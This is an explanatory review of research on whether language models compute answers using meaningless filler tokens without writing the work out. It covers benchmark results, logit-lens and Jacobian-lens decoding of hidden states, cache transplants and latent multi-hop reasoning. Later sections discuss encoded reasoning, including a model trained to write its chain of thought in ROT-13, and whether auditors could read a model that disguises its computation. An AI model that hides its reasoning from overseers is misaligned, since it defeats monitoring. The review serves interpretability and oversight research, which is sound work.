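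Short chains fit well within the limit. Naming the element whose atomic number is the sum of tungsten's and carbon's takes a round of lookups, an addition and another lookup. A 61-layer model could take twelve such dependent steps in one pass if each needed five layers, or four if each needed fifteen. These layer counts are invented, and only experiments can supply real ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also warn that practical networks are often far less efficient than the theoretical optimum, so a model may run out of steps well before it reaches the bound.

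A model could also run a very wide search without writing anything, testing thousands of combinations at different positions and collecting the result in a later layer. Some intermediate values would depend on others, but no combination could build on the outcome of a long series of others. The depth limit doesn't rule out this kind of search, which is more structured than a vague boost to the right answer, whether or not it counts as reasoning.

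The theory predicts that if a standard transformer learns to use meaningless tokens, they should help most with problems that split into many independent parts, and much less with problems in which each step depends on the one before.

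## Do models answer better when given meaningless tokens?

Meaningless tokens generally did not help the large models that researchers tested in 2023, but they do help several later ones. On arithmetic and short puzzles, putting a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer has raised the later models' accuracy by a few points to about 30, though the reason is much less clear.

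### Early failures and a trained success

A chain of thought might help because of its content, or because it gives the model more tokens to compute over. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extra tokens alone help by replacing a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning with "..." tokens on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The number of tokens increased in steps of five, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy never rose, and on some sets it fell slightly.

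The test left little room for an effect to show. Real reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra word problems, but by less than five on six of the other sets, and it lowered accuracy on one. The finding of no effect therefore depends mainly on the algebra problems.

Pfau and colleagues cite similar failures for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. To find out whether transformers were unable to use filler or had not learned to, they trained a small one, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on their puzzle about three entries that add to zero modulo 10. With dots, it got every answer right on lists of 12 entries. A version without dots got 66%, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many steps.

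To learn this, the small model needed help from training examples, half of which spelled out the sums of all the pairs, a method that still works when each dot handles one pair independently. On lists of 14 entries, models trained only on dots stayed at about 71%, no better than models without dots. When Pfau and colleagues tried training examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to use the dots. Steps in written reasoning usually depend on earlier ones too, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

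### Filler and repeated problems

By the end of 2025, some models benefited from meaningless tokens without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. Each prompt included ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately with only the number. Greenblatt also prefilled the reply, writing its opening ("Answer:") for the model so that it couldn't reason in text first.

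Inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, a difference far too large to be chance. Dots and lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin that printers use, worked about as well. On generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%.

Repeating the problem had much the same effect as adding filler. Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% on the competition problems when the prompt stated each one five times, and 59.8% on the arithmetic problems with ten copies. Some weaker models gained more from repeats than from filler. On the competition problems, Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 31.6% to 35.8% with repeats and to 32.7% with filler.

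Repeating the problem can help a model for a reason that doesn't apply to meaningless tokens such as dots. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) explain in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that a model cannot attend to later tokens, so if a list of options comes before the question, it has to process the options without knowing what the question is. If the prompt is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Across 70 combinations of model and test, doubling the prompt brought 47 significant gains, by a fairly lenient standard, and no significant losses. The gains were larger when the options came first, as expected if this explanation is right.

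The largest gain came on a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, where the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help in these tests, which used models available in early 2025.

Greenblatt also found many null results. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing measurable from filler on either set of problems. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems with filler. On arithmetic, however, the same kind of filler cut its score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. Very long filler also tends to help less. Opus 4.5's arithmetic score peaked with the count to 100 and fell to 55.5% with a count to 1,000.

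The prompt said that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem". A reader of the post objected that the model might have treated this as a hint that the right answer mattered, so Greenblatt varied the wording to check.

| Prompt given to Opus 4.5 | Accuracy on competition problems |
|---|---|
| No filler, and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
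| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| Filler promised but left out | 45.8% |

The description made almost no difference, so the modest benefit comes from the tokens themselves. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could write out its reasoning, so filler gave only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Greenblatt also warns that filler may improve only arithmetic, which even the word problems in the set often require.

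### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues published a wider comparison. They tested 13 models on arithmetic problems that follow Greenblatt's design and on multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The models were given ten solved examples and then 1,000 problems of each type, with or without a count from 1 to 100 before the answer.

| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Change with filler | Multiplication without filler | Change with filler |
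|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no prefilling) | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (no prefilling) | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
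| GPT-5.5 (no prefilling) | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |

The standard error of a score near 50% on 1,000 problems is about 1.6 points, so the losses here, none larger than three points, may be due to chance, but the larger gains are not. Several models benefit on one task but not the other, and filler seems to help little when a model's score without it is very low. GPT-5.5 answered nearly every problem correctly without filler, so these problems are too easy to reveal an effect in the strongest model tested.

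The paper's abstract gives the largest improvement as 13 points, but the table shows a gain of 30 for Opus 4.6. The 30 is unreliable because Anthropic doesn't let outside users prefill that model's replies, and a model that is only told to answer at once sometimes writes out its reasoning anyway, especially on hard problems. Baherwani and colleagues discard those replies, so the ones they keep come disproportionately from easy problems. When Opus 4.6 had to produce the count itself, it wrote out reasoning as well as the count in about 90% of its replies, which left only about 10% to score.

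Opus 4.5's results show how much this selection can distort a score. In one setting, the model wrote out reasoning in 61% of its replies, and the other replies were 67.4% correct. When the opening of the answer was prefilled, it almost never wrote out reasoning, and its accuracy was 57.0%. Scoring only the replies without written reasoning would therefore have nearly doubled the apparent gain over the 45.8% baseline, from 11 points to almost 22.

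The paper doesn't identify the result behind the 13 points. The figure may come from another arithmetic setting, where Opus 4.5 almost never reasoned in text and scored 58.3%, 12.5 points above the baseline.

Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random tokens. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, though random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. In another test, filler helped models follow an extra instruction that depended on a property of the answer, which they had to work out without writing down.

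### Larger gains on short puzzles

Brauer and colleagues report the largest gain not affected by the selection problem. They chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and their prompts contained five solved examples, each with the same kind of filler as the question.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
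| Two facts added together | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations because the original was too hard for it. The scores with filler seem to be the highest from a sweep over kinds and lengths of filler, which makes the smaller gains look better than they are. But every length of filler significantly improved scores on the equations.

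Counting filler raised DeepSeek V3's net accuracy on the tungsten type of question only slightly, but it changed many individual answers. On 135 of the 1,500 questions, or 9%, it changed a wrong answer to a right one. For the net gain to be so small, it must also have changed many right answers to wrong ones, so filler disturbs the computation as well as improving it.

Surprisingly, filler helped most on the equations. The example takes four operations (giving 102, 81, 243 and 164), each of which uses the previous result, and filler adds width to a transformer's computation but hardly any depth. The result contradicts the simple prediction that filler should help much less when steps depend on each other. It is still consistent with the depth limit, because DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems without filler, so the chain evidently fits within its layers.

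Filler may help the model find the right values. The real prompts also contain irrelevant definitions, and the question comes after all of them. Without filler, only the last few tokens can attend to both the definitions and the question. Filler adds more positions that can attend to both, as does a second copy of the problem. This conjecture would explain why filler and repeats bring such similar gains for the strongest models in Greenblatt's tests.

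Not every large model benefits. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained to reason in text, did benefit when Brauer and colleagues prefilled an empty thinking section. Its score rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

The experimenters supplied the filler in all these tests. In a further test, they let Kimi K2.5 write its own after seeing solved examples that showed how. On the equations, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These scores cover only the 71% of attempts that followed the format, so selection could have affected them. But counting raised the score about as much as supplied filler did, which suggests that selection isn't the main cause of the gain.

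### Work on the question, or a side effect?

Filler may help because the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. One control is to put the filler before the question, where the filler tokens cannot attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler in that position. Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler. Placed after the question, the filler raised multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7% and arithmetic accuracy from 45.8% to 52.5%. Placed before the question, it gave scores of 73.4% and 44.2%, neither clearly different from the baseline.

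This control favours the explanation that the model uses the filler to work on the question, but moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer. If the model benefited from that distance, or from having other tokens in between to attend to, filler would also help only when it came after the question.

A more precise test keeps the filler but stops it from attending to anything before it, including the question. Baherwani and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, without any solved examples. The model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with counting filler, and 60.7% with the filler's attention blocked. In another set of runs, with a lower baseline of 41.8%, filler raised the score to 47.2%, or 48.8% with the block in place.

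This gain cannot come from the model working on the question, so it must come from a more general effect, perhaps on positions or on how the model distributed its attention at the answer position.

This result can't be assumed to hold for every model. Qwen3-235B benefits from filler only in some settings, and Baherwani and colleagues found no single mechanism that covered all their tasks and kinds of filler. The blocking test would be more informative on DeepSeek V3 with the equations, where the gain is eight times as large. The available evidence for that model comes from a different intervention, in which copying cache entries at the filler positions from one question to a second pushed the model's answer to the second towards the answer to the first. Work on the question at the filler positions may therefore explain much of the gain in one model and little of it in another.

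### How tokens could help without doing any work

In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 500 competition mathematics problems, with long strings of slashes inserted before the question. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

The slashes take a share of the attention and leave less for the real words. Because the slashes are all alike, they also contribute nearly the same vector each time. For a token in the question, the result is roughly

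new attention output = λ × old attention output + b,

where λ is a little below 1 and b comes from the slashes. Shi and colleagues traced the main consequence to the feed-forward part of the first layer, where fewer of the internal values were close to zero. They then pushed near-zero values outwards directly, without adding any tokens, and this also improved the scores. A model can thus benefit from meaningless tokens that compute nothing about the question.

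This mechanism could plausibly account for a point or two, but it seems too weak to explain the larger results. Some of the models scored above 70% on hard problems, which suggests that they were writing out solutions rather than answering immediately. If the mechanism explained the gains in Opus 4.5, filler before the question should also have produced them.

### When the kind of filler matters

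In Greenblatt's tests, the choice of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5 when the length was the same, as we would expect if only the number of extra positions mattered. The choice mattered more for DeepSeek V3. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet in order brought similar gains on questions combining one fact with a number, but accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled sequences.

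Qwen3-235B is far more sensitive. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten solved examples containing the same filler. The fillers that hurt most without examples tended to help most with them. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler hurt the model without examples, while all 17 helped it with ten examples, by 2.1 points on average.

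This reversal counts against any explanation based only on the amount of computation, which is the same for every filler of a given length, and against the idea that some tokens have better vectors than others. The effect depends on both the filler and the rest of the prompt. Unfamiliar filler digits may interfere with the digits in the question until examples show that the filler doesn't affect the answer.

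Filler can also change how a model responds rather than how well it calculates. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right with ten examples and no filler. Fibonacci numbers and dots raised its accuracy by about 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. With these lists, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names into the Fibonacci numbers, the names caused the same problem even when they made up only a quarter of the filler.

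A drop that large is not evidence of how well the model can multiply. Smaller gains and losses could have a similar cause if filler makes a model slightly more or less likely to follow the expected format. The software that runs the model also affects the score. The same Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% without filler when run through an outside service, a difference larger than most of the filler effects in the table of 13 models.

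### Attempts to train the ability

If filler tokens help a model work out an answer, training should teach it to use them better. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-235B on multiplication with reinforcement learning. They let the model choose its own filler and rewarded only correct answers. It soon settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits, and its accuracy without solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

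The improvement did not depend on the filler. On 10,000 problems, the trained model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with no filler, a difference well within chance. The model's choices of filler were also not a good guide to what helped, since the NATO alphabet lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in tests after training.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B to imitate filler sequences and answers from Opus 4.5. It learned to reproduce the sequences and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate when it left them out. They think this is to be expected, because whatever makes filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its hidden states, and a count from 1 to 100 contains no trace of it. The small transformer that learned to use dots, by contrast, had written examples that showed how to divide the problem among the dots.

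## What do the hidden states at meaningless tokens contain?

Researchers can examine the hidden states at filler tokens to find out whether a model works on the question there. In DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, those states contain numbers that are needed for the solution but don't appear in the text. The evidence from Qwen3-235B is much less specific, and some of the benefit that model gets from filler is unrelated to the question.

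### Dots in small transformers

In an early check, Pfau and colleagues took a small transformer that had learned to use 184 dots on lists of 14 entries, froze everything except the final attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of the dots were available. An efficient method would need about half the dots, because 184 is enough to add every pair of entries roughly twice.

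The retrained layer might have done some of the work, so the researchers repeated the test on a model whose puzzles were easy enough to solve without dots. That model needed only 2% of its dots for a perfect score. So the states at the dots did hold useful work on the harder puzzles, but the test doesn't show what that work was.

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to read these hidden states with the logit lens. In a similar four-layer model, the first two layers decoded to numbers from the written solution. The last layer decoded to dots, often with a number as the second-ranked token. Bharadwaj concluded that the model does the reasoning first and then overwrites it with dots.

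The training data suggest a simpler explanation. Half of the examples had written working where the others had dots, so the model could have learned to rank a written step second whether or not it was using the dots. Bharadwaj's method for recovering the steps also fed each recovered token back into the model, so from then on the model was writing out its working. The lists had only seven entries, and Pfau and colleagues found that a model could learn to solve lists of six without dots.

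### From the question to the dots to the answer

Brauer and colleagues studied much larger models that had no special training with filler. They first examined attention on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. With or without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, but filler changes how the model divides the rest.

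Without filler, the answer position put 15.8% of its attention on the question at layer 40, more than at any other layer. With filler, that share fell to 3% or 4%, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions put 5% to 12% of their own attention on the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions put about 20% on earlier filler. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer.

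Attention weights show where information could have come from, but not what it was. The rows of slashes that Shi and colleagues put before their questions also drew attention away from the real words, although the slashes contained no information.

### Two facts and their sum

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position and checked whether the top-ranked number was one of the intermediate values. For questions that require adding two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers, just before the answer.

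With ten dots, on questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number was easiest to read at the "Filler:" label before the dots, where it ranked top in 79% of cases at layer 50. The second number was easiest to read at one of the dots (58% at layer 51), and the sum at the answer position (88% at layer 59). The dots therefore seem to hold mainly the two numbers, while the sum is clearest after the dots and in a later layer. A value may form earlier than the layer where it is easiest to read, because the logit lens works poorly in early layers.

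Two checks gave similar readings. Brauer and colleagues had used a compressed model with most of its parameters stored in 4 bits each. In the 8-bit version, the only notable change was that the peak for the second number moved four positions. A different decoding method, the Jacobian lens, gave the same three peaks, with scores within two points.

The questions the models got wrong are also informative. This table shows how often each value was among the top two numbers when the readings from all filler positions were combined.

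| | DeepSeek V3, right answers | DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | Kimi K2, right answers | Kimi K2, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Their correct sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models recalled both facts but failed to add them. They searched for the correct sum and didn't find it, but a model that is about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to have the correct sum in its last layers. It may have added the numbers and made a mistake.

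The top row gives better support. The two facts were easier to find when the answer was wrong, apparently because no sum took one of the top two places. If the model had represented a wrong total at the dots as strongly as a correct one, that total should have displaced the facts just as well.

When the models failed to give the last letter of a capital city's name, by contrast, the name itself was harder to find than when they succeeded, by 10 points for DeepSeek V3 and 16 for Kimi K2. In some of the failed cases, the models probably failed to recall the capital.

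### Moving the cache from one question to another

To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions, a donor and a target. They replaced the target's KV-cache entries at the filler positions with the donor's in every layer, but left the target's question in place. They then checked how highly the donor's answer ranked among the target's possible next tokens.

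| Transplanted entries | Pairs | Rank of donor's answer before | Places gained | Donor's answer became the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number: all filler | 500 | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| Equations: all filler | 409 | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| Two facts, first one changed: all 53 positions | 405 | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 positions where the first fact is readable | 405 | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
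| The other 41 positions | 405 | 88 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Two facts, second one changed: all 53 positions | 436 | 90 | 58 | 2.8% |
| The 16 positions where the second fact is readable | 436 | 90 | 49 | 1.1% |
| The other 37 positions | 436 | 90 | 12 | 0.2% |

In one-fact addition, the donor's answer moved from 96th place to 11th, and in the equations it moved from 236th to 15th. If the filler only provided extra positions, it shouldn't matter which question the entries came from.

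The experiments on single facts are the most convincing. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens had found the first fact produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect, so general disruption can't explain the result. The lens was evidently detecting something that the model uses.

Complete swaps were uncommon. In the equations, the transplant altered 34.7% of the answers, but more than four in five of the altered answers were not the donor's, so most of the changes were damage. The filler could still be important, because the answer position could also attend to the target's own question, which gave the model two conflicting sources. In one-fact addition, the swap rate rose from 13% to 22% when the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target incorrectly.

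A larger difficulty is that the donor's final answer may have been transplanted along with the intermediate values. In every experiment, Brauer and colleagues tracked the correct answer to the donor's question. The dots contain traces of such answers. The final result was among the top ten decoded numbers in 54% of correct two-fact cases with ten dots, and in 80% of correct equations. So the model may have copied the donor's total instead of adding the donor's fact to the target's number. A donor with the same total as the target, such as gold plus hydrogen for tungsten plus carbon, would have ruled out copying. The transplants establish that the filler entries carry content about a specific question and that the model uses it, but they are less conclusive about whether the model computes the sum from the facts stored there.

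### Decoding the values without labels

The heatmaps behind these findings require knowing which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also built a decoding procedure for an auditor who doesn't know them. It requires no training and no labelled examples:

1. Record the hidden states at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network, and subtract each token's average probability over many questions. This removes tokens that appear regardless of the question, such as formatting.
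3. Add up the scores across layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The table shows how often the right value, or both values in two-fact addition, ranked in the top two. It covers only questions the model answered correctly. The judges were two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

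| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts added together | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts added together | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| A letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| A letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

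The overall range is 35% to 85% without a judge and 82% to 94% with the better judge. Training a model to reason in text doesn't seem to make the values harder to find. In Kimi K2.5, which was trained this way, both atomic numbers were in the top two in 80.6% of cases without a judge.

One of the decoded lists begins with the Chinese character for boron, and its next entries include "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". The question was presumably about boron (element 5) and neptunium (element 93). Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, although "Californ" might be there only because californium and neptunium are related elements.

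A judge that knows atomic numbers could get 5 from the word "boron" without finding a 5 in the list, so Brauer and colleagues changed the lists to see what Sonnet was relying on.

| List given to Sonnet, two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Full list, with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |
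| List from a different question (ten dots only) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row rules out lucky guessing. Brauer and colleagues conclude from the other two tests that the judge selects numbers already in the list rather than generating them, but this is too strong for DeepSeek V3. Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39% of cases after they had been removed from the list, even though the random replacements may have misled it. It must have worked many of them out from the element names. Part of the 82% therefore reflects the judge's knowledge of chemistry, and the names show only that the dots contain information about the question, which a model could have copied from the question itself.

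The equations avoid this problem, since their variables have meaningless names and the judge adds nothing. In one example, the model must get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and only the 50 appears in the prompt. The middle value, here 79, is the value of a named variable. The procedure found the middle value among the top two numbers in 82% of cases. When it wasn't ranked first, the next value in the chain was ranked first two-thirds of the time.

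The starting number, the only one of the five values given in the prompt, was the hardest to find. It appeared in the top five in 22% of cases, compared with 95% for the middle value and 86% for the one after it. The states at the dots are therefore not just copies of numbers in the question.

DeepSeek V3 may not compute the middle value at the dots, though. Each variable depends on an earlier one, so the model could work out the 79 while it reads the definitions, before it reaches the question or the filler. It would then retrieve the 79 at the dots and continue from there, which would also explain why the earlier values leave so little trace.

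### One pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues compared how DeepSeek V3 arranges these values under three conditions, with 500 sets of equations in each. With no filler, the whole chain appeared at the answer position, with the earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

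The pattern with dots therefore looked more like the model's usual single pass, stretched over more positions, than like a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues caution that this visual comparison of averages on one task does not prove that the underlying methods differ. Averages also can't show whether the model divides the work among the dots or repeats the same steps at each one.

An ordinary transformer could hardly arrange the work differently, since each dependent step needs a higher layer. The layout is evidence against a long chain of reasoning that advances from dot to dot, which the depth limit rules out anyway, but not against a short chain that runs up through the layers. The no-filler condition suggests that DeepSeek V3 can carry out such a short chain at a single position.

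The case for calling this reasoning is that intermediate values appear in a sensible order and that transplants affect the answer mainly at the positions where those values are readable. This is much more specific than a general boost from extra tokens. But Brauer and colleagues chose tasks that break down into steps with a number or a name for each, and they limit their claims to such tasks. If filler also helps on problems whose partial results have no number or name, this method would probably find nothing, so the high recovery rates don't show how often the benefit of filler comes from such values.

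### Qwen3-235B and the choice of filler

Baherwani and colleagues examined Qwen3-235B on a different task, counting the variables in a short piece of code. Animal names used as filler helped the model a good deal, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. To locate the difference, they ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and replaced the hidden states at all the filler positions in a given layer with those from a run with animal names. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

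recovery = (accuracy after replacement − accuracy with Fibonacci) / (accuracy with animals − accuracy with Fibonacci).

| Layer (of 94) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Replacing the states in an early layer closed more than 90% of the gap, and Baherwani and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit arises early. But a hidden state at layer 0 contains little more than the token itself, so replacing it is almost the same as typing animal names in place of the numbers. All the later layers then compute what they would have computed for animal names, so recovery should be high whichever layers produce the benefit. As Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge, early states may influence later computation without containing its results.

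The decline in the higher layers is more informative. Replacing the states at layer 70 no longer helps, presumably because later positions have already read the information they use from the filler tokens at earlier layers.

No single position was enough to close the gap. The order of the filler also mattered. Putting 50 animal names before 50 Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. These results differ from those for DeepSeek V3, where a dozen positions carried most of the effect of one fact, but the two experiments measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues swapped one kind of filler for another, whereas Brauer and colleagues swapped content from one question for content from another. Only swapping content between questions can show that filler positions hold information about a particular question.

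Baherwani and colleagues also trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average of the hidden states across the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% by guessing. The reported scores are all consistent with a test set of 150 questions, which would make the standard error about four points, so the advantage of animal names is probably real. In Qwen3-235B, then, the answer is easier to predict from the hidden states when the filler is helpful. But the probes were trained to predict only the final answer, so we don't know whether the model builds it from intermediate values at the filler tokens.

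### Unwritten but readable

A row of dots reveals nothing about the question, but Brauer and colleagues could recover many of the values that the model held while processing the dots. The computation is still residual with respect to the text, because a reader could not find a value such as 79 by studying the dots alone. Whether it is unreadable also depends on the reader's tools and access, since someone with the hidden states can recover part of it.

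Fang and Marks (2025) used a forerunner of the decoding procedure in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. At around layer 58, the logit lens tended to give the English word that the model was about to finish writing in code. A second language model could turn the decoded words into readable paragraphs without knowing the cipher.

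A codebreaker could also have read that text, but couldn't read a string of dots. Fang and Marks had trained the model on enciphered copies of its own English reasoning, which may have preserved the English inside the model. They warn that a code arising during reinforcement learning might be harder to read.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Brauer and colleagues used as a check. It estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the words the model produces, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The logit lens, by contrast, assumes that vectors mean the same thing in every layer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed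 the content this lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning, so that content appears to matter for such reasoning.

Both lenses mostly detect ideas that correspond to a single token. An intention to deceive has no such token, although a judge might infer it from related words. Brauer and colleagues note that their lens also misses anything a model does through its attention patterns or in directions that don't affect the vocabulary scores. The procedure also requires the complete hidden states, about 50 megabytes per question, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. DeepSeek V3 was under no pressure to make its states hard to read, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether an auditor could still decode a model that had learned to disguise its computation as ordinary activity.

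## Can models chain facts or steps without writing them?

Ordinary transformers can sometimes chain two facts without writing anything down, and the best recent ones can sometimes chain three. Adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon doesn't test this ability, because a model can look up both numbers at once. In a question such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", the second lookup needs the result of the first, the name Stevie Wonder. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the unwritten name in the middle the bridge entity. If e₁ is the song, r₁ means "singer of" and r₂ means "mother of", then

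bridge e₂ = r₁(e₁), and answer e₃ = r₂(e₂).

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't prove that a model took both steps. The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, whose name appears so often near the song's title that a model could name her without first identifying John Lennon. The training text may also state the answer outright, or the model may guess a popular name.

### Early evidence of a bridge

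Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as one asking for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". To test the first hop, they changed a phrase such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase. The name of the bridge entity, here Stevie Wonder, became more likely in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To test the second hop, they strengthened the name in the hidden state and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases.

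Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, above the 25% chance baseline. But unrelated effects that occur 70% and 60% of the time would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the overlap adds no evidence that one hop feeds the other. Results also varied widely by question type. In up to 23% of the 52 types, the evidence for both hops appeared more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

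Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove the shortcuts by discarding questions the model still answered correctly without the song or the word "performer". They then copied hidden states into a second prompt that led the model to describe what each state represented. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8, at the end of the phrase that described it. The answer first appeared around layer 17, at the end of the question.

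The bridge entity could be found in 48% of the cases this model answered incorrectly and 49% of those it answered correctly, so many failures must have come after the first hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern, in which a model retrieves the bridge entity but its higher layers often don't use it.

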